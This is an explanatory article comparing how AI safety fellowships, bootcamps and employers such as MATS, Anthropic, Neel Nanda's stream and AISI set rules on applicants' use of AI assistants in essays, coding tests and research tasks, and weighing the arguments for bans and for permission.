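# Rules on AI assistance in AI safety training programs and technical work tests

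## The programs, the tests and the rules they set

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work is programming. Researchers train small neural networks, search large ones for the mechanisms behind their behaviour, and build tests of what a model can do. Many newcomers enter the field through short training programs and research fellowships. The fellowships and the organisations that later hire from them choose people partly by giving them tasks that resemble the work.

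An AI assistant is a language model that writes, explains or debugs code or text on request. The term also covers agents, which carry out whole tasks. AI assistants can help with nearly all the exercises and tests in this field and can do some of them alone, so whoever runs a course or sets a test has to decide whether people may use them. AI safety organisations have made different decisions, and several do not state theirs in their public guides for applicants.

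### A bootcamp, some fellowships and the employers

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London bootcamp whose purpose is teaching. For its seventh run, in January and February 2026, it planned to take around 30 people for four or five weeks, with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. Participants build and train their own transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They then study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and evaluations, where they write a multiple-choice benchmark and run current models on it. On most days early in the course, they work through structured programming exercises in pairs. The later material is more open-ended, and the course ends with a one-week research project. Although ARENA selects its participants, in three steps that begin with a form taking at most 90 minutes,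 its stated mission is to give people the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute to the field. It lists using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to streamline learning among the subjects of the optional first week.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a highly selective fellowship in supervised research. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, each on an independent project with a mentor who meets them for at least an hour a week. Most also see a research manager weekly. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium. With a mentor's endorsement, they can then apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program,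 so a mentor's opinion after those 12 weeks matters a good deal. MATS planned its summer 2026 round, the largest to that date, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a similar fellowship. Anthropic Fellows work full-time for four months on an empirical project under the company's researchers, aiming to produce a paper or other public output. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer. Candidates must be fluent in Python. They go through an application and reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and finally a research discussion.

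LASR Labs, another fellowship, puts people in teams of three or four in London to write a paper in 13 weeks. It lists MATS, PIBBSS, ERA and the Pivotal Research Fellowship as similar programs. The Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months, according to the announcement *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*. SPAR applicants answer general questions and questions about particular projects, and each mentor judges the answers by their own criteria.

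Employers have no course to teach. They want to know how someone will perform in a particular job, and they test at length:

- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, may use a code screen, take-home tasks, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers* page. In its general advert, METR (2026) promises to pay for any work test that should take more than an hour.
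- OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes pair coding, take-home projects or technical tests, and then four to six hours of final interviews.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sets technical applicants one or two skills assessments. UK AISI's *Careers* page gives technical interviews and take-home coding tests as examples.

### One applicant's path through MATS

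Applicants to the empirical track of the MATS round that starts on 19 January 2027 first completed a general application, which closed on 6 September 2026. They described their background, named two referees, wrote two essays of about 200 to 600 words, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. MATS needs one rule on AI for the essays and another for the test. Using AI to correct an essay's grammar leaves the applicant's thinking intact, but using it to write the essay replaces that thinking, so the essay rule has to draw a line somewhere between the two. The test has no such middle ground, because AI can supply the answers.

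MATS applicants who advanced took one or two standardised assessments in September. These cover technical implementation, tested in a coding task of three to five hours, and research taste, meaning good judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time. Whether to allow AI assistance needs a separate decision for each. Banning it makes the coding task less like the daily work of a researcher who uses an assistant, but if it is allowed, it is harder to tell how much of the code reflects the applicant's skill. In the research-taste exercise, an applicant who used an assistant would be relying on its judgement, when MATS wants to assess the applicant's own.

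Applicants then chose streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors, and answered each stream's own questions. The answers were usually short, though some streams ask for a longer research proposal. At this stage an AI assistant could provide the idea as well as the wording, so the streams need a rule on its use too.

Mentors read these applications in October and early November. They often also hold interviews and set their own work tests, and they need a rule on AI assistance for both. For example, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors a stream, runs a research sprint for his applicants and has to decide what AI use to allow in it. Mentors then rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process gives each successful applicant one offer.

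The question of whether to allow AI arises at seven points in the MATS application: the essays, the reasoning test, the coding task, the research-taste exercise, the stream questions, the interviews and the mentors' own tests. MATS bans language models at all of them by default, but an individual form or work test may lift the ban. One of its 2026 coding assessments had a built-in AI assistant.

MATS has also used language models to assess applicants. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, its analysis of the summer 2026 round, reports that about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. This was the first round with a central review; until then each stream had reviewed its own applicants. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum, so it could have been the first to assess an AI-generated essay. At the second stage, language models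 graded the remaining applications against rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the resulting score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution consisted of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

### Some terms from testing

In a *work test*, applicants do a task that resembles the job or research, and the organisation scores it as part of selection. For instance, applicants taking the MATS research-taste test evaluate a hypothetical research direction. A *take-home* is an unsupervised work test that applicants do in their own time and place, usually over two to five hours. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI models covertly pursuing goals), lists a take-home of 2 to 2.5 hours on its *Careers at Apollo* page.

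A test's *construct* is the ability its designers want to measure. For the MATS coding task, the construct is skill at technical implementation, and a high score is only evidence of that skill. Much of the disagreement about AI assistants is about what the construct should be. One person may want a coding task to show how well the applicant programs, while another may want the same task to show how much working code the applicant can deliver by a deadline with every available tool.

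*Predictive validity* is how closely test scores track later performance. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A coding test would have high predictive validity if the fellows who scored highest on it in September were also those their mentors rated highest the following April.

*AUC* (area under the curve) suits outcomes with only two values, such as selected or rejected. It is the probability that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every selected applicant outscored every rejected one. MATS calculated an AUC of 0.634 for its research-taste test, from 393 applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.570 to 0.694. This means that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream had ranked would outscore a randomly chosen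 one whom no stream had ranked about 63% of the time.

That AUC measures how well test scores agree with mentors' choices, and mentors can choose badly. It doesn't show whether the test predicts how well applicants' research will go. The mentors may also have known the test scores when they ranked applicants, which alone would raise the AUC. MATS cautions that the AUC probably overstates what the test would achieve across all applicants, because streams chose whether to use the test and the applicants who took it had stronger applications on average (a mean composite score of 2.68, against 2.25 for those who did not).

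### Four kinds of rule

An organisation can forbid AI assistants, permit them, require them, or set different rules for different stages.

A test that bans AI assistance produces an *unaided score*. If people comply, the score reflects what each of them can do without AI.

When a test permits AI, applicants decide whether to use it, so some get an *assisted score* and others in practice get an unaided one. The score depends on the applicant's skill, whether they use an assistant, and which assistant they know or can pay for. Permission can also be partial. On its *Technical Assessments* page, the testing company CodeSignal offers clients one setting with full AI assistance and another that limits AI to help with syntax and documentation. For clients who want a ban, it sells detection that flags AI-assisted behaviour. AI safety programs may be among its users, since a comment under the *Astra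 Fellowship apply by May 3rd* announcement mentions a CodeSignal round.

When a test requires applicants to use an AI assistant, rather than just permitting it, working with the assistant becomes part of the task. Everyone has one, usually the same one, and assessors can look at how applicants direct it and whether they catch its mistakes. Applicants can no longer choose to write every line by hand, and the test measures something closer to supervising a programmer than to programming.

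Some rules combine these approaches by varying with the stage of the application. The British Civil Service, which AISI belongs to, has such rules. Its *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* allows applicants to use AI to structure their examples, check their grammar and rehearse interview questions, but not in any live assessment or to complete tests of personality and ability, such as numerical tests. The stated reason is fairness, so that selectors assess everyone on merit. Such rules allow the help with preparation that a well-connected applicant might always have had from a friend, but not help with the assessments themselves.

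### What a rule does in a test and in a course

A test's rule on AI use determines what its scores mean. In the summer 2026 results from MATS, for example, people who took the research-taste test were sorted into four tiers, from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations", and MATS separately labelled 24 applicants "cheated" after flagging them for misuse of AI tools.

| Label | Applicants | Mean score | Share that streams ranked |
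|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.38 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.17 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.89 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.62 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.24 | 12% |

The flagged group's scores were indistinguishable from the best group's, yet streams ranked the flagged applicants about as rarely as the weakest ones. MATS concludes that streams looked past the score where there was evidence of misuse. The flagged group is small, and 12% of it is only three people, but the reason for discounting their scores doesn't depend on the group's size. If an applicant broke the ban on assistants, a score of 64 is evidence about the applicant and a model together, in unknown proportions, rather than about the applicant's judgement alone. Had MATS permitted assistants, the same 24 results would have been legitimate, but every score in the table would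 have measured performance with assistants allowed rather than unaided judgement.

In a course, which has no test score to protect, the rule on AI assistance determines what people practise. If a pair at ARENA write a transformer themselves, they practise turning an idea into code and run into the errors that come with it. If an assistant writes it, they practise describing what they want and reading and checking the result. A teacher can reasonably want either, so banning assistants is a choice of exercise, like having a piano pupil play the left hand alone for a week.

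A learner who ignores a ban on AI assistance mostly affects their own education, and perhaps their partner's, but an applicant who ignores one may take a place from somebody who complied. Selectors therefore have to worry about enforcement more than teachers, who can often rely on the learner's good sense.

Fellowships face both problems in turn. Until MATS sends out offers, it is testing applicants, many of whom it will reject. From January, the accepted applicants are doing research and their mentors want results, so a rule that made sense during testing in September may only slow them down.

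### What other organisations publish

Anthropic, like MATS, publishes guidance for candidates on AI use. Other organisations publish little on the subject. The table adds two employers, Google DeepMind (Google's AI research company) and Redwood Research (a safety research organisation whose short careers page directs would-be fellows to MATS and Astra). "None" means that the relevant document contains no rule on AI, though the organisation may still give applicants one with the task.

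| Organisation | Stages | Rule on AI | Reason given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pair coding, take-home projects or technical tests; final interviews | None in its interview guide | – | Undated |
| Google DeepMind | Initial, skills and final interviews | Free to use in preparation; not in live interviews or interview tasks unless told otherwise | None | Undated |
| UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert | Written application; technical assessment; several interviews | AI may support the application, but its content must be true and come from the applicant's own experience; no separate rule for the technical assessment | Passing off AI-generated ideas as one's own is plagiarism | Closed 30 September 2026 |
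| Redwood Research | None listed | None on its careers page | – | Undated |
| METR | Code screen, take-home tests, interviews, work trial | None on its careers page or in its job adverts | – | Careers page undated; adverts created between January 2023 and March 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Take-home of 2 to 2.5 hours; interviews | None on its careers page | – | Undated |
| LASR Labs | Skills assessment, interview | None in its winter 2027 announcement | – | Deadline 20 September 2026 |
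| SPAR | General and project-specific questions | None in its advice on answering them | – | Undated |
| Astra, strategy stream (Constellation) | Screening; mentors' work tests or writing samples; interview | None in its list of stages | – | Undated |

The two rules in the table hardly overlap. Google DeepMind's rule covers the tasks and interviews, and the company gives no reason for it. AISI's rule covers the written application, and its advert gives no rule for the technical assessment. The Civil Service guide only partly settles whether applicants can use AI in that assessment. A take-home coding test is a test of ability, which suggests a ban, but it is not a live assessment, and the guide does not mention coding. An AISI applicant given a take-home test would be wise to ask whether AI is allowed.

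OpenAI tells candidates that its recruiters will send them details of each assessment when they reach it, and those details could easily include a rule on AI use. A rule sent privately helps the applicant who receives it, but is less useful to someone deciding months earlier whether to practise with an AI assistant.

Of the organizations that don't say whether applicants may use AI, Apollo Research is the most puzzling. It lists an "AI-native working style", meaning fluent, daily use of AI tools and coding agents, among the qualities it looks for, and it describes its take-home as closely tied to real tasks on the job. An applicant could fairly conclude that Apollo expects them to use AI on the take-home. But Apollo also calls it an "independent" exercise, which a cautious applicant could read as a ban on AI.

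## The case for work done without AI

Anthropic tells applicants when they may use AI at each stage of the application and explains why. Its guidance is therefore the best first-hand source for the case for a ban, even though Anthropic sells an AI assistant that its own staff use every day.

### Anthropic's rule since February 2025

By 2 February 2025, Anthropic was asking job applicants not to use AI assistants "during the application process" (quoted in Willison 2025). It said it wanted to understand an applicant's "personal interest in Anthropic without mediation through an AI system" and to evaluate "non-AI-assisted communication skills". Applicants had to tick "Yes" to confirm that they had read this and agreed. The next question on the form was why they wanted to work at Anthropic, with a note that great answers were often 200–400 words long.

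Neither reason concerns programming. In *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates*, Fortune reporter Emma Burleigh (2025) pointed out that the request covered every vacancy, including those for legislative analysts and account executives. Anthropic seems to have written the rule with the essay in mind. In *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*, Burleigh (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said in May that the company wanted "signals on what candidates value" and was open to updating the policy as AI tools advanced.

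Anthropic updated its ban on applicants' use of AI in July 2025. Burleigh (2025) reported the change in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, but wrongly dated the original ban to May. Burleigh speculated that the ban had been hard to police, that the new rule would get candidates using Claude, and that a company that uses Claude in its own recruiting could hardly deny it to applicants. Jimmy Gould, Anthropic's head of talent, said only that the company was experimenting and being open about its approach, with fairness and bias in mind.

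Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* sets out the current rules:

| Stage | Rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV and application questions | Write the first draft yourself, then use Claude to refine it | It wants to see real experience, but Claude can improve how an applicant describes it |
| Take-home | No Claude unless Anthropic says otherwise | To assess the applicant's "unique skills and strengths" |
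| Preparing for interviews | Use Claude to research the company, practise answers and prepare questions | None specific to this stage |
| Live interviews | No AI unless Anthropic says otherwise | To see "how you think through problems in real time" |

Anthropic promised to review these rules regularly as AI improved, but in late November 2026 the July 2025 rules were still in place. The one notable change since then came from a single team. In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic hiring manager who has led engineering on Claude's desktop coding app, announced in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) that he had stopped giving candidates coding interviews. Seldo (2026) notes in *A proposal* that people often misreport his decision as company policy. Applicants to other teams will probably still face a coding round, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing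 Claude is better at them* (2026).

Anthropic's ban on AI doesn't extend to reference material. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells technical candidates that they will code live and can look things up. It asks only that they know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough not to lose time. So the unaided interview isn't meant to measure how much an applicant has memorised.

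### MATS's stricter rule

By default, MATS bars applicants from using language models to "write any part" of an application. It warns that it monitors for language-model use and may disqualify people who break the rule. MATS doesn't give its reasons alongside the rule.

In practice, MATS's rule differs from Anthropic's on written answers. An applicant who drafts an essay without AI and then asks Claude to tighten the sentences is following Anthropic's advice and probably breaking MATS's rule. It is unclear whether a model that only corrects the commas has "written" part of an essay, so a cautious applicant will correct them without AI.

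MATS does not contradict itself by requiring applicants to write unaided while language models do much of the grading. An essay is evidence about whoever wrote it, whether a person or a model reads it. Some applicants may still resent the arrangement, and Anthropic, by contrast, assures candidates that it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. But an applicant who distrusts the grader has a complaint about the grading, and letting everyone submit Claude's prose would not fix that.

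### A score that describes the applicant

One argument for testing applicants without AI is that selection should measure how they differ. Anthropic already has Claude, and every new employee will have it too, so hiring someone adds the person and not the model.

The argument gets stronger as models improve, because a model that can pass a test alone will lift nearly everyone who uses it to about the same score. In Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, the company, which makes AI tools for researchers, reports that a coding tool could solve most of the technical tasks in its two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. (Elicit concluded that the old format was obsolete, which is a different response from banning the tool.)

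Suppose two applicants, Ines and Karl, use an AI assistant on a take-home task to write a program that puts a set of questions to two language models and reports which model did better. The assistant writes nearly the same working program for both, and each applicant scores 85 out of 100. They then do a similar task without AI. Ines scores 75 and can explain what her program would do if a model failed to reply, while Karl scores 35 and can't explain what his would do.

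The assistant's program counts a missing reply as a wrong answer. This flaw didn't show in the take-home because every request got a reply. Some months later, whichever of Karl and Ines got the job uses the program to compare two models on 1,000 questions. Model A fails to reply to 100 of them and gets 720 of the other 900 right, so the program reports 72%. Model B replies to everything and gets 760 right, or 76%. Karl would report that B is better. Ines would wonder about the missing replies and find that A was right on 80% of the questions it answered. If the failures were random, Karl is wrong and A is the better model.

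A selector who saw only the two scores of 85 would have to choose between Ines and Karl at random, but the unaided scores make the choice easy. However, the example assumes that the applicant with the higher unaided score is the one who notices the problem, and whether this is true of real applicants is an empirical question. A selector could also distinguish them without a ban, by letting both use the assistant and then questioning them about the code.

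Rieseberg complains that a coding interview score can describe a person accurately and still be useless. He writes that small coding challenges used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams, and that they no longer are. He has watched fairly new engineers overtake colleagues who are probably better coders. His view is worth taking seriously because he hires for Anthropic, which is so far ahead in its use of AI. But it is one manager's impression, without figures, and the engineers he watches have already passed Anthropic's hiring process. Among people who all passed a test, the remaining differences in their scores may predict little, even if the test kept out many who would have failed at the job.

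His teams also build products, and users complain when an app has a bug. But if a research script ranks two models in the wrong order, the result may go straight into a paper, and only the person who ran the script is likely to catch the error.

### Knowing when the assistant is wrong

Willison (2025) argued that people need to understand programming themselves to notice an assistant's mistakes, and gave an example from another programmer, Armin Ronacher. Ronacher had asked an assistant to build a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send to a service in a given time. The result worked, but it stored its data badly and had no jitter, a small random delay that stops blocked users from all trying again at once and overloading the service. Ronacher called the faults "easy to fix if you know rate limiters, dangerous if you don't". Willison added that programmers need to know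 what jitter is, and why anyone would want it, to use the tools at this level.

Such a mistake is dangerous because the code still runs and passes a quick trial. Only someone who already knows what a good rate limiter contains will see that something is missing.

Anthropic's experience suggests that checking AI output is becoming a larger part of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and employees now build tools to monitor the agents' work.

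If nobody can read it all, people need enough understanding to know where to look, but perhaps not the kind that a traditional coding test measures. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. For a fellowship, this supports banning AI in a test of research taste more than in a test of how fast someone can write a data loader.

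Rieseberg compares setting a small web-programming challenge today with quizzing people about assembly, the low-level language that programmers once had to write by hand. He says Claude is now better at both. The comparison is good, but it omits why most programmers could forget assembly. Compilers, the programs that now produce it, are so reliable that hardly anyone needs to read their output. AI assistants aren't yet that reliable. If they become so, the argument from fundamentals will no longer hold for ordinary code, just as it no longer holds for assembly.

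The fundamentals worth testing will keep changing. Ronacher's example is more than a year old, and a current assistant might well add the jitter unprompted. The remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler, such as a control condition that looks sensible but doesn't control for the right thing. People need more knowledge, and a different kind of knowledge, to notice these mistakes.

Another problem is that the argument supports banning assistants in a different exercise from the usual one of writing a program from scratch. It shows that applicants should be able to find the faults in an assistant's work, and Elicit agrees that the ability to review AI-generated code is increasingly important and that its absence is "conspicuous". The most direct way to test that ability is to give applicants AI-generated code and ask what is wrong with it. They would have to do this without an assistant, because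 it might find the faults for them.

### The same conditions for everyone

Employers outside AI safety often defend their bans as a matter of fairness. Datadog, a software company, says that its limits on AI in interviews ensure "a fair and authentic process for everyone". Two Chairs, a mental-health provider, says in its *AI Usage Policy for Hiring* that keeping AI out of live interviews makes its hiring consistent. The British Civil Service gives a similar reason for its rule.

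If applicants can use whatever AI tools they have, the test partly measures what they can afford. One applicant may pay for the strongest model and have used it daily for a year, while another has the free version with a weekly limit. Banning AI for everyone removes that difference.

This is a good argument against letting applicants bring their own assistants, but a much weaker one against giving everyone the same assistant, as MATS did in one of its 2026 coding assessments. Some applicants would still have more practice with assistants than others, though an employer whose staff use AI all day may want to reward that practice.

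A ban on AI also doesn't stop applicants from getting other kinds of help. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching from current OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who work anonymously. Applicants who can't afford that can practise with Claude, a cheaper but inferior substitute, so Anthropic probably makes its process fairer by encouraging AI use in preparation. Letting applicants polish their writing with AI would also help those writing in their second or third language, who gain the most from having a model correct their English, but MATS's rule forbids this. MATS may think essays it can trust are worth that, but the rule puts these applicants at a disadvantage.

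A ban on AI makes conditions equal only if people obey it, so many employers now hold skills tests in person or under supervision. Take-home tests are unsupervised, which makes the fairness argument weakest for the test where a fellowship might most want to use it.

### In the applicant's own words

Anthropic's first reason in February 2025 for wanting applicants to write without AI was about motivation. A model can write 300 persuasive words on why anyone wants to work on AI safety, so a selector learns little about an applicant's motivation from a statement written that way.

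Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues more generally that AI has made opinions almost effortless to produce, so the difference between generating a position and holding one matters more than it did. On this reading, Anthropic wants people who can still think independently without AI. This is Huxiu's interpretation, not Anthropic's statement, but it fits what the company has said about wanting to see how applicants think.

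Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining the company for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money. The worry is plausible, since a job there can pay up to $850,000 a year plus equity, according to The Decoder.

An unaided essay is a poor way to find out what somebody cares about, because good writers have an advantage and a friend could always have written it. Anthropic seems to have accepted this in July 2025, when it allowed candidates to use Claude for written answers but not in interviews. Its "culture interview" covers values, worldview and ethical dilemmas, and The Decoder reports that a candidate who fails it has almost no chance of an offer. According to Huxiu, interviewers ask repeatedly about candidates' past choices and give credit for well-reasoned criticism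 of Anthropic. Candidates can rehearse with Claude beforehand, but it is hard to script answers to a series of follow-up questions about, for example, why they left their last job.

MATS has too many applicants to interview them all, so for most of them the written application is all that a person or model will assess. A program that relies this heavily on the essay has reason to be stricter about who writes it, which may be why MATS forbids AI assistance that Anthropic now encourages.

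The case for requiring applicants to answer in their own words is stronger for questions that test reasoning than for questions about motivation. If applicants ask a good model which of three research directions is the most promising, it will give them all much the same sensible answer. A mentor reading forty of these answers would learn very little about the applicants' research taste, because the answers would mostly reflect the model's.

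### Forbidding in the test what the job requires

The obvious objection is that Anthropic forbids applicants to do what it will expect of them as employees. Burleigh had reason to call the original policy ironic, since Anthropic's form encouraged people to use AI "during their role" in the same sentence that asked them not to use it when applying. The current guidance has the same tension. Anthropic says it is looking for "candidates who excel at collaborating with AI", but by default it rules out AI in the two stages where a candidate could demonstrate that skill.

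Other technology companies, by contrast, allow or require AI in interviews. Google has begun letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews so that the interviews resemble the job, Huxiu reports. The design company Canva replaced its interview round on computer-science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI, according to Seldo.

The best reply is that a test doesn't have to resemble the whole job. An optician covers one eye to test the other, even though people normally use both, because the stronger eye could compensate for the weaker one and the optician might miss the problem. In the same way, Karl's assistant compensated for his weaknesses, and the selector found this out only by taking the assistant away.

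That reply works if the ability under test matters in the job and the selector tests the rest of the job elsewhere. Rieseberg now doubts that the first condition holds for small coding challenges. An organisation that tests only unaided work could unknowingly reject someone who is mediocre alone but excellent with an AI assistant.

A weakness of Anthropic's default rules is that a candidate can complete the whole process without having to show any skill at working with Claude in an assessment. Anthropic can address this by allowing AI in particular tests, as its performance-engineering team does with its take-home, and it tells applicants that it will say clearly when they may use AI. MATS can do the same under its own rule. The case for unaided work supports including some of it in either organization's selection process, but it doesn't justify excluding AI from every stage.

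## The case for letting people use the tools of the job

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, selects fellows for his MATS stream through a small research project, and he strongly recommends that applicants use language models for it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives learners similar advice.

### Nanda's admission task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally, using the numbers that make up a model and those it computes as it runs. For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to pick a problem in this field, spend about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and send him a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary, and general study beforehand didn't count towards the limit.

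Nanda let applicants use language models for coding, writing or anything else, because he wanted to gauge how well they would do as researchers, "which includes whatever tools you'd actually use". But they were responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and he warned that he would reject anything that read like "LLM slop", meaning careless model output. Because he judges the result, he doesn't have to work out which sentences a model wrote. An applicant who submits a model's vague draft will probably fail, whether or not they noticed it was vague.

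The project is only the first round of selection. About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda then takes about eight of them for the 12-week program, mainly based on the sprint. If someone passed the first round mainly because of an AI assistant, he still has two more weeks of their work to judge before offering them a place. An employer who makes an offer after one take-home test has much less work to judge.

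The summer 2026 round had the same structure, with applications due on 23 December 2025 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). Neither that announcement nor MATS's winter 2027 page for the stream, *Neel Nanda*, includes a rule on AI. The 2025 rule may have changed since, so applicants would need to check the current task instructions.

### What is left to measure when code is cheap

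Little of such a project needs to be programming. For example, in an exercise for beginners from *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) suggests running 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones through a small language model and recording its internal activity. Subtracting the average activity for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a "steering vector". Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes should make the text happier, and a second model can judge whether it does.

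An AI assistant can write the code for this in minutes. Say the average rating rises from 4 out of 10 to 7. An applicant could stop there and report a success. A more sceptical one would also try a random vector of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would raise the rating. If the rating stays at 4, the steering vector has probably captured something about happiness. The sceptic might then remove the vector and tell the model to write cheerfully. If that scores 8, the vector's effect is real, but the vector is less useful than a one-line instruction. The assistant could write the code for all of this, but the sceptic's write-up is much better because the sceptic asked better questions.

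Professional researchers make the first applicant's mistake too. Nanda gives the example of a published method for making a model lose selected knowledge. The original paper attributed the method's success to a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because any vector that large broke the model. Better programming would not have corrected the original explanation.

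Nanda looks for clear writing, well-chosen problems, scepticism, pragmatism and technical skill, and his ideal application teaches him something new. Most of these qualities are easier to see when an assistant writes the code. Someone who had to write it all by hand might spend the 12 hours getting the first result and never reach the random vector, so a ban would make the test depend more on programming speed.

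An applicant's choice of problem may be a weaker signal than it seems. Nanda publishes a long list of suggested problems and is more excited by work close to his own interests, so a good choice may only show that the applicant read the list. In his guide, he also tells beginners not to worry yet about having original ideas, a skill that takes months to develop. Newcomers' decisions during the project probably reveal more.

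A bigger problem is that AI can increasingly supply the research judgement as well as the code. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes giving an early version of its agent a model trained on DNA, the *E. coli* genome, some example code and a request to find interesting features inside the model. The agent identified several and presented them in a detailed figure. One, which tracked a type of RNA, had been found before. The agent's assignment was uncomfortably close to what Nanda asks of applicants. His task works only while good applicants add something that an agent working alone would not, and he would have to check this again whenever a better model appears.

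### A realistic task and a realistic score

The general argument for an open rule is that people will use AI on the job, so a test that allows it should better show how they will work. In February 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described how his own work had changed (quoted in Willison, 2026). To see whether an idea was worth pursuing, he used to build something himself or ask a student to run a quick trial. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer using almost no human effort and a few days of computing.

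This matters for fellowships because a new researcher might once have run these quick trials. If supervisors now give that work to an agent, testing how well applicants do it by hand selects for skill at a disappearing part of the job. Supervisors still need people who can decide which questions are worth asking and whether to believe the first answer.

Realism doesn't guarantee that a test predicts performance, though. Nanda calls his own task a fairly realistic simulation of research but his assessments "super noisy". His results are encouraging. The typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading conference, and in one 2025 cohort five of the eight had little previous experience of interpretability. A selector who relied on CVs might well have missed those five. However, they had also come through the research sprint and had Nanda as a supervisor, and nobody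 knows how the people he rejected would have done with the same help. MATS's own data don't resolve this either, because *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of several cohorts, excludes his separate process from its stream-by-stream results.

### Honest applicants

An open rule also avoids penalising people for obeying it. In yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant describes a MATS coding test that banned AI but had no supervision. yeedrag scored the full 600 points and put the average at 540. An honest 540 could lose out to a cheat's 600, and an honest 600 loses value too, because a mentor can't distinguish it from a model's. (By yeedrag's account many mentors gave the score little weight anyway, and some people got in with 480 or 500.)

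When Nanda permits AI, applicants can use it openly or choose to work without it. But his time limit still depends on applicants reporting their hours honestly, since someone who works for 40 hours and reports 20 gains an unfair advantage. Agents also make the limit harder to define, because an applicant can leave several running overnight.

### Who pays for the tools

Those agents cost money. In September 2025, Nanda's guide said that the best paid models were far better than free ChatGPT and recommended a $20-a-month subscription to those who could afford one.

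For applicants who couldn't, he recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then among the best models and free to use. (He works for Google, and told applicants that this wasn't the reason.) He also gave everyone the same large text file of papers, tutorials and library code to load into the model, so newcomers didn't have to know which documents to include. Recommending a free model was sensible in 2025, but it works only when a free model is close to the best paid one, and a program would need to check that before each round.

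A program can also give applicants credit to spend on AI. MATS gives each fellow $24,000 of computing. Giving $20 to each of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 would have cost $44,000, less than the computing budget of two fellows. Giving it only to the 393 who took the research-taste test would have cost under $8,000.

Credit helps the poorest applicants most, but it doesn't stop a richer one from spending another $500. A program that wants equal conditions must either cap spending, which again relies on applicants to obey, or have everyone use the same supplied assistant. The second option is fairer but somewhat less realistic, because people can't use their own setups. For a short coding test, that loss of realism seems acceptable. For a 20-hour project, credit and a good free model are probably enough, since the applicant's decisions should matter more than a little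 extra computing.

### Twenty hours of an applicant's time

Time may be a bigger barrier than money. Nanda's task takes several times as long as MATS's own coding assessment. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs, including 22 on MATS and 17.5 on the Astra Fellowship. If 300 people each spent 16 hours on Nanda's task, they would spend 4,800 hours in total, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Nearly 270 of them would not reach even the online phase.

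Nanda replies that he has tried to make the task worth doing whatever the outcome. He reports that applicants often learn a lot, and that some unsuccessful ones enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research careers. In a comment under his guide, he says a weekend project teaches newcomers more about whether the field suits them than a lot of reading would. Permitting AI strengthens this reply, because applicants practise research as they would really do it and may finish with something they can show others.

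However, the people who write to thank Nanda are not a fair sample of those he rejects, and the benefits are clearest for those who reach the online phase. Five people from one cohort who got no further with him found other MATS mentors through taking part. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

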